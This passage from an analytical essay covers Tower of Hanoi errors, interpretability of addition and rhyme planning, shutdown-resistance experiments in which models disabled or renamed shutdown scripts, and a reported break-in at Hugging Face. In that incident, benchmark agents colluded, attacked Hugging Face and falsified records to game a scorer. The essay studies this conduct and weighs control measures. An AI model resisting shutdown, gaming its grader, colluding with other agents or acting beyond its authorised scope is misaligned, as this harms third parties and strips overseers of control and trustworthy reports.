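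Independent slips don't fit the results exactly, though. They would put the first error at about the same place on average in any long puzzle, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fitted their data badly. They propose that small inaccuracies in a model's attention build up over a long text until they push the output across a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. If q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

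1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at 31 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If slips were independent and accuracy were also 63% at 100 moves, it would be 87% at 31 and 40% at 200. Accumulating errors therefore keep accuracy nearly perfect at first, then make it fall more steeply than independent slips would.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels so that memorised solutions would not work, and they gave the models the binary rule. Accuracy still collapsed, close to the predicted curve. They take this as evidence that accumulated errors caused the collapse, rather than a failure of reasoning.

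The fit makes their explanation plausible, but they fitted it to answers and did not measure errors in attention. A different assumption about how quickly errors build up fitted comparably well. Shojaee's group narrowed the possibilities a little by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens. The model still collapsed at eight disks, which rules out unlucky token choices as the main cause but not inaccuracies in the activations.

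The 2025 scores are out of date, and their thresholds should not be read as current limits. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system called MAKER that splits the Tower of Hanoi into tiny steps and has models vote on them. It completed the more than one million steps needed for 20 disks without a mistake. The leading models of late 2026 solve research-level mathematics problems, and even older models can easily write a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

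### Two paths to 95

To find out which procedure a model uses, researchers have to look inside it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for parts of the network that is easier to interpret. It breaks the activations down into 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. For a given prompt, an *attribution graph* shows which features influenced one another and the output. Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers checked their interpretations by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

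When the model added 36 and 59, the researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

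The model gives the answer that carrying would produce, but it describes its procedure incorrectly. This isn't surprising, because it learned to add by getting sums right and learned to describe addition from texts that explain the school method. Ordinary text prediction would not have forced the two to match. The finding concerns a sum that the model answered directly. If a model writes out the ones, the carry and the tens before answering, it can use those digits in later steps, and the description may then be part of the procedure.

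The school method and the two paths should also fail on different problems. In 32 + 53 there is nothing to carry, so a system that sometimes fails to carry will get it right. A system whose rough estimate is sometimes too vague could still answer 75 or 95 instead of 85. With 36 + 59, both faults can lead to the answer 85, so we couldn't tell from that mistake alone which procedure had failed.

Other researchers give different accounts of arithmetic in other models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each recognise a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the probability of answers that fit it. No neuron can do the sum alone, but together they usually favour the right answer. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that models place numbers on a helix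 and add them by rotation, using a version of the Clock algorithm from the dispute over modular addition.

These accounts may conflict less than their titles suggest. On a circle that repeats every 10, the number 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180, the position of any number ending in 5. A circle that repeats every 100 puts the sum at 342 degrees, the position of 95, and an imprecise reading of that angle would give the sum's approximate size. So a rotation could produce both of the paths in Lindsey's account, and the neurons that carry it out might look like a collection of heuristics when examined one at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku may also add differently from the models in the other two studies, but that can't be the whole explanation, because those two studies disagree with each other even though both examined GPT-J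 and Pythia-6.9B, two older open models.

A single model may use several methods. Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's errors were erratic. The formula worked when they made the model split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure. They suspect that without this procedure, the model uses different algorithms for sums of different lengths.

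A system that adds correctly may not contain the rule for adding. Griffiths and colleagues discuss a similar inference in cognitive science, where people long took rule-like behaviour as a sign of explicit symbols and rules in the mind. Neural networks now show several kinds of behaviour that researchers had "assumed to require explicit symbolic mechanisms". Griffiths and colleagues conclude that rules still describe the problem a system solves, at Marr's computational level, but that the representations it uses to solve that problem may be quite different.

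### Rhymes chosen before the line

Lindsey's group also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, so it did not improvise the line word by word until it needed a rhyme.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tests the finding on openly available models, describes the interventions by Lindsey and colleagues. They suppressed the features for the two rhyme words and added one for "green", taken from another poem. When they tried this at each position in the prompt, it changed the predicted last word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time.

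This is good evidence that the model represented the end of the line in advance and that this representation influenced what it wrote. Two candidate words were active, which is one item on the checklist for search, but these experiments don't show the model rating whole lines and picking the best. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, and they could not tell whether the model hadn't planned in the rest or their transcoder had missed the features. *Planning or Improvisation?* notes that they also gave no figure for how strongly they steered the model.

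*Where's the Plan?* (2026) suggests that many smaller models do improvise their rhymes. It trained probes on 1,000 couplets and compared how well they did at the line break and at the first word after it. If a model prepares its rhyme at the line break, the probe there should do clearly better. Only the largest models in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families showed this advantage. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, any difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The paper calls the representations "planning-compatible", a suitably careful term for evidence from probes.

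*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced how the models it studied rhyme couplets. They began the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line of verse became active and made the model look back to the end of the first line for the sound to match. Their couplets also rhymed, so a reader who saw only the finished verse could not tell it from the work of a model that had chosen its rhyme in advance.

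### Which procedures count as reasoning

Some disagreements would remain even if researchers had a complete description of the procedure. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a sequence of valid steps from a starting position to a goal. By that definition, a few lines of code can reason perfectly about the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee's group would presumably object, because they distinguish using a tool from understanding a problem. They cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook. But when Shojaee's group gave models the algorithm, the models had to do little more than follow a rulebook. If following a rulebook perfectly doesn't show understanding, then making a mistake while following one is weak evidence of a lack of understanding.

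If reasoning required error-free performance, people would not qualify either. Most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake if they had to dictate 1,023 moves without looking at the disks. Ku and colleagues note that both people and language models are more likely to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. Griffiths and colleagues point out that people get lost in sentences with several nested clauses, which linguists have attributed to limited memory rather than a gap in their grammar. Some of the failures of neural networks on long inputs may have a similar explanation.

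Experiments can test whether a failure has such an explanation. Keller and Eisenmann describe a dispute over whether language models can keep track of what other people believe. In one standard test, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that they expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 failed to infer that the person would know what was inside. He concluded that such models probably lack a theory of mind, the ability to keep track of other people's mental states. Pi and colleagues later found that many errors of this kind disappeared when the prompt spelled out the consequences of changes like the transparent bag. That points to a gap in the models' information about transparent bags and leaves open how they represent beliefs.

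## Motives attributed to agents in shutdown tests and a real break-in

Researchers have reworded prompts to find out why some models interfere with being switched off. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported this behaviour in 2025 after giving models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that the machine would shut down if they asked for the next problem. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did this often, sometimes even when it had been warned about the message and instructed to comply.

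A model that disables the shutdown script stays on and can finish its maths task. Its behaviour therefore fits both the as-if claim that it aims to survive and the as-if claim that it aims to complete the task.

### Stricter instructions

In *Shutdown resistance*, Palisade Research first tried making the instructions clearer. One version said that the model must allow itself to be shut down even if it had not completed the task. Another added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the interference, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the script.

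Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among those that sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism, though models differed substantially. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising if the only problem is confusion about priorities, because developers generally intend the system prompt to have more authority.

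*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates three claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will do so, and that future systems will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments support the first claim. Inferring the third from the first requires premises about how the behaviour changes with ability and with the stakes, and the maths problems provide little evidence about either.

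### Survival or an unfinished task

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda built a similar test to investigate the motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to call a command repeatedly to receive its tasks, then submit all its answers at the end. The third call revealed that the next one would shut the model down, so complying meant losing the chance to submit.

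They ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted the model as compliant only if its next action was the call that would shut it down. The table's predictions assume that a model that aims to stay on puts that aim above following instructions.

| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once | Prediction if it aims to stay on | Prediction if it aims to do what the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
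| No advance warning | 7% | resists | keeps working |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% | resists | unclear, because the instructions conflict |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% | resists | complies |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% | resists more strongly | complies |
| Shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% | resists | complies |

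Many of Gemini's actions in the other 93% of episodes were harmless, such as trying to submit early or save its results, so 93% is not its rate of sabotage. In the version with a warning, however, its actions in the remaining 16% of episodes included trying to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it.

The researchers also tried the versions with 100% compliance on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 episodes each, and saw no resistance. Finding no resistance in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and finding none in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%. The researchers don't claim that their wording would work in other environments.

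This method works for the same reason as moving the exit in the corridor. In Palisade's test, staying on and finishing the task required the same actions. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task let the agent finish without avoiding shutdown. In both experiments, the two descriptions predict different behaviour in the new situation, so nobody has to inspect the network to tell which one fits.

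The results are strong evidence against a survival drive that overrides clear instructions. They don't rule out a weaker one, as the researchers acknowledge, because every version of the test with full compliance also told the model to shut down. A better test for a weak preference would offer two equally good ways to finish the task, one of which ends with the machine shut down, and give no instruction about which to choose. If the experimenters varied the order and wording of the options, a model that didn't care about staying on should show no consistent preference between them.

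The experiment also doesn't identify the mechanism behind the behavior. One network might have learned to remove whatever blocks a command, unless the prompt states an exception. Another might predict how the shutdown would affect its task and compare the alternatives. Either network could produce every figure in the table. They might behave differently with an obstacle that neither had encountered in training.

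### Palisade's reply and the dispute over instrumental goals

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and agreed that the behaviour came substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks. They disagreed about how well clear wording works, because the instruction that had brought resistance to zero in Google DeepMind's test did not do so in Palisade's. When DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's stricter prompts in their own environment, they too found them less effective than DeepMind's wording. Both groups found that small changes in wording have large effects.

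In 33% of the non-compliant episodes without a warning, Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With a warning, this rose to 89% of a much smaller number of episodes. One commenter had compared the test to a maths quiz in which you have agreed to hand over your pen if asked, so hiding it would be strange. An author replied that an escape room is a better comparison. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, a player may reasonably suspect that getting round the announcement is the puzzle.

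Another commenter thought that "instruction ambiguity" missed what was worrying. The commenter argued that staying on is useful for almost any task, so a model that works this out will resist shutdown whatever its task, unless something stops it. On this view, Gemini had followed that reasoning and merely gave explicit instructions more weight. An author distinguished resisting shutdown because it would interfere with the current task from a general tendency towards self-preservation that a model carries from one task to another, and thought the first explained all the results.

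The commenter replied that the narrow version is dangerous enough, because in every new conversation a model could rediscover that staying on is useful. The author was less worried, because developers who can set a model's goals in each conversation can also limit how it pursues them. They agreed that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would probably not have stopped the resistance here. The author thought this was because the model could not tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. The dispute is therefore partly about how far a written limit extends to actions it doesn't mention, which researchers can test through behaviour alone.

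### The comparison with ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises a wider body of research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers would reject. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers then collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe famously signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim.

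Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see the same weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation. For example, one chess study counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also just have played badly. But they accept the study's claim that o3 often cheats, because o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games.

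Summerfield's group suggests that a less menacing cover story could serve as a control for shutdown tests. For example, a prompt could tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered between them, nobody would conclude that it threatens humanity. The group considers this conflict formally equivalent to many findings about shutdown, in which a model has to choose between solving problems and letting itself be switched off.

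The dessert test would show whether shutdown adds anything to the effect of conflicting instructions, and DeepMind's experiment answers much the same question. But the comparison does not cover what the models did. Renaming a shutdown script removes an obstacle, which would be a problem for the operator even if a conflict over desserts could produce equally inventive behaviour.

Their objection to mental vocabulary is more directly about linking premises. They argue that "deception" requires an agent to mislead somebody while privately representing the facts accurately, and that researchers should be cautious about using the word where they can't establish this. They also compare a language model to an actor. An actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone, and the performance doesn't predict how the actor will behave off stage. This is a good objection to inferring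 lasting desires from one invented scenario, which many of the studies used.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a real incident, not a scripted scenario. It happened while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not give access to the flag.

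METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 of those then took part in an attack on Hugging Face and gained access to private data there. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

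Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified flaws. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. So they spent days looking for ways to make a flag look legitimate, interfere with the scoring or learn more about how it worked, and they hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues. OpenAI had not set up a check on how flags were obtained, and an agent could have received a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had.

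This mistake is evidence about motive. An agent that aimed for a pass and knew the real scoring rule would have submitted its flag and stopped. The agents' actions make sense only given the rule they wrote about, which is good reason to think their description of the scorer influenced what they did. The written description itself may have had this effect, since a model's earlier reasoning is part of its input as it continues.

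METR also had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
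| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents had understanding or reaching the scorer as their main motive, and about 30 had finding solutions or records. METR therefore judged that the attack seemed primarily motivated by a wish to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers.

The judgement is plausible, but the evidence for it is imperfect. METR did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying. It had taken part in the attack itself, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The 700 participants were not 700 independent observations, because nearly all of them ran the same model and had read the same messages. A model's description of its own procedure can also be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's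 account of how it did addition showed.

### Pursuing a score, doing the task or following others

The evidence least supports the reading that the agents were trying to complete the task as OpenAI had assigned it. The instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, and the agents discussed this restriction at length. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. METR's investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task.

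The agents' behavior fits better with the pursuit of a passing score. Many were looking for ways to cheat before they had found any other agents, so imitation can't explain how the search began. One agent removed an experiment it had set up to learn about the scorer because it judged the risk to its own result too high. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise lists reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the developers did not intend) among its lessons for alignment. Saying that the agents pursued a score is still an as-if claim. It leaves open whether they valued reward itself, which is also an open question for the coding models that wrote about their graders.

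But concern for their own scores doesn't explain why agents helped one another so freely. Some ended their own runs or risked failing to provide the rest with information. Several of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had seen a flag they should not have known, so they had little to lose by helping, but this doesn't explain why they helped. One researcher told METR's investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and this training may have carried over to messages from strangers.

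The influence of other agents is clearest in how the attack spread. The share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of a breakthrough that one agent announced to the rest. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Agents could also restrain one another. When one asked whether it should email a researcher to request access to data, another objected on ethical grounds, and the email was not sent. Agents took on different jobs and followed assignments as well as examples, so "imitation" is too narrow a word for this influence.

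I think the most likely account combines the last two readings. The pursuit of a pass started the search for a way to cheat, and a tendency to cooperate turned it into a joint attack. Experiments could test this account in the way that DeepMind tested the survival drive:

| Change to the situation | If agents pursue their own pass | If they try to do the assigned task | If they follow other agents |
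|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions say truthfully that any correct flag earns a pass | they submit the flag and stop | they keep looking for the intended solution | they stay as long as the others do |
| Agents can't contact one another | they still try to fool the scorer | they still work on the program | they don't attack anyone |
| Other agents propose an attack that can't affect any score | they ignore it | they ignore it | they join |

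METR's investigators could not run such tests on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident.

The break-in also bears on the criteria that Summerfield's group set. Some agents altered records of their actions or gave malicious files innocent descriptions. Some also wrote openly in their reasoning about creating a false record for the scorer. The accurate and misleading versions both exist as text, so "deception" is a reasonable word for this behavior. It doesn't follow that the agents were scheming against people. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They also showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, where a person could have read about the plan.

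### Which precautions depend on the mechanism

A common reply to criticism of mental vocabulary is that the harm doesn't depend on how the agents' motives are described. Whether the agents wanted a score, played a role or followed a crowd, they obtained real data and Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion. A prediction may also be useful without a mechanism. A developer who doesn't know what produces a behaviour can still act on a prediction of it, such as that agents with impossible tasks and large budgets will look for ways round the scorer.

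Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model capable of harm creates a risk even if it has no tendency to cause any. They think this is a different kind of risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. DeepMind's results with clarified prompts support this view, since telling the models to accept shutdown was enough for them to comply. But clear instructions are not always enough, because the Hugging Face agents were told which method to use and looked for ways round those instructions.

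Many precautions need no account of motive. Developers can put the off switch on a machine the agent can't reach, keep logs where it can't change them, withhold credentials, and cut off network access when it behaves unexpectedly. These measures depend on what an agent can do, so they work equally well against a planner, a bundle of habits or a confused follower of instructions, provided the agent can't get around them.

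Other measures depend on having the right as-if description. Clarifying which instruction takes priority helps if a model resists shutdown because it wants to finish its task, but would do little against a strong survival drive. Removing impossible tasks from a benchmark should reduce cheating by agents that are trying to pass, but would do less for an agent that joins in whatever its peers are doing. Training that agent to treat its peers' messages as information rather than orders might work better. Developers can use varied tests to choose between these measures without looking inside the network.

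Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on a claim about mechanism, because it assumes that the reasoning helps produce the model's actions and will continue to do so. Removing a motive by editing the network also depends on a claim about mechanism. A commenter on the DeepMind study suggested looking for an "avoid shutdown" direction in a model's activations and checking whether it becomes stronger when the prompt tells the model to refuse. Before relying on removing that direction, researchers would have to show that it affects what the model does and that the model doesn't resist in some other way.
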